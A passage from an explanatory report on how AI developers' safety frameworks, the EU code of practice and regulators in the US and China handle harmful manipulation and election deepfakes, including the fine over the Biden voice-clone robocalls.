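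Developers' safety frameworks deal with a different danger. They list abilities that could lead to very severe harm, which the company tests for before it releases a model. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through usage rules and misuse monitoring. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025, meaning a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

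Like Google DeepMind, the EU treats harmful manipulation as a risk that developers should track. A separate EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists it as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models. OpenAI signed that code, so it has to consider the risk even though its own framework no longer tracks it. The assessments are meant to identify models that could influence people on a large scale, so an ordinary generator that makes one convincing fake would probably pass.

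### Who has faced penalties

The best-known US penalty for an election deepfake involved audio. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the state's primary. The FCC did not need a deepfake law to fine him $6 million, because the fine was for disguising where the calls came from. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

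Enforcement against misleading ads has so far been mild. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, began enforcing its testimonial rule by sending warning letters. In Montana, the regulator's actions during the primary helped the challengers in court by showing the judge that the threat of prosecution was real.

China has acted on a larger scale. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, its internet regulator reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing over 960,000 pieces of content. But the campaign covered many kinds of misuse, including missing labels, and the regulator also censors political speech, so the high number of removals is poor evidence that Chinese viewers see fewer deceptive videos.
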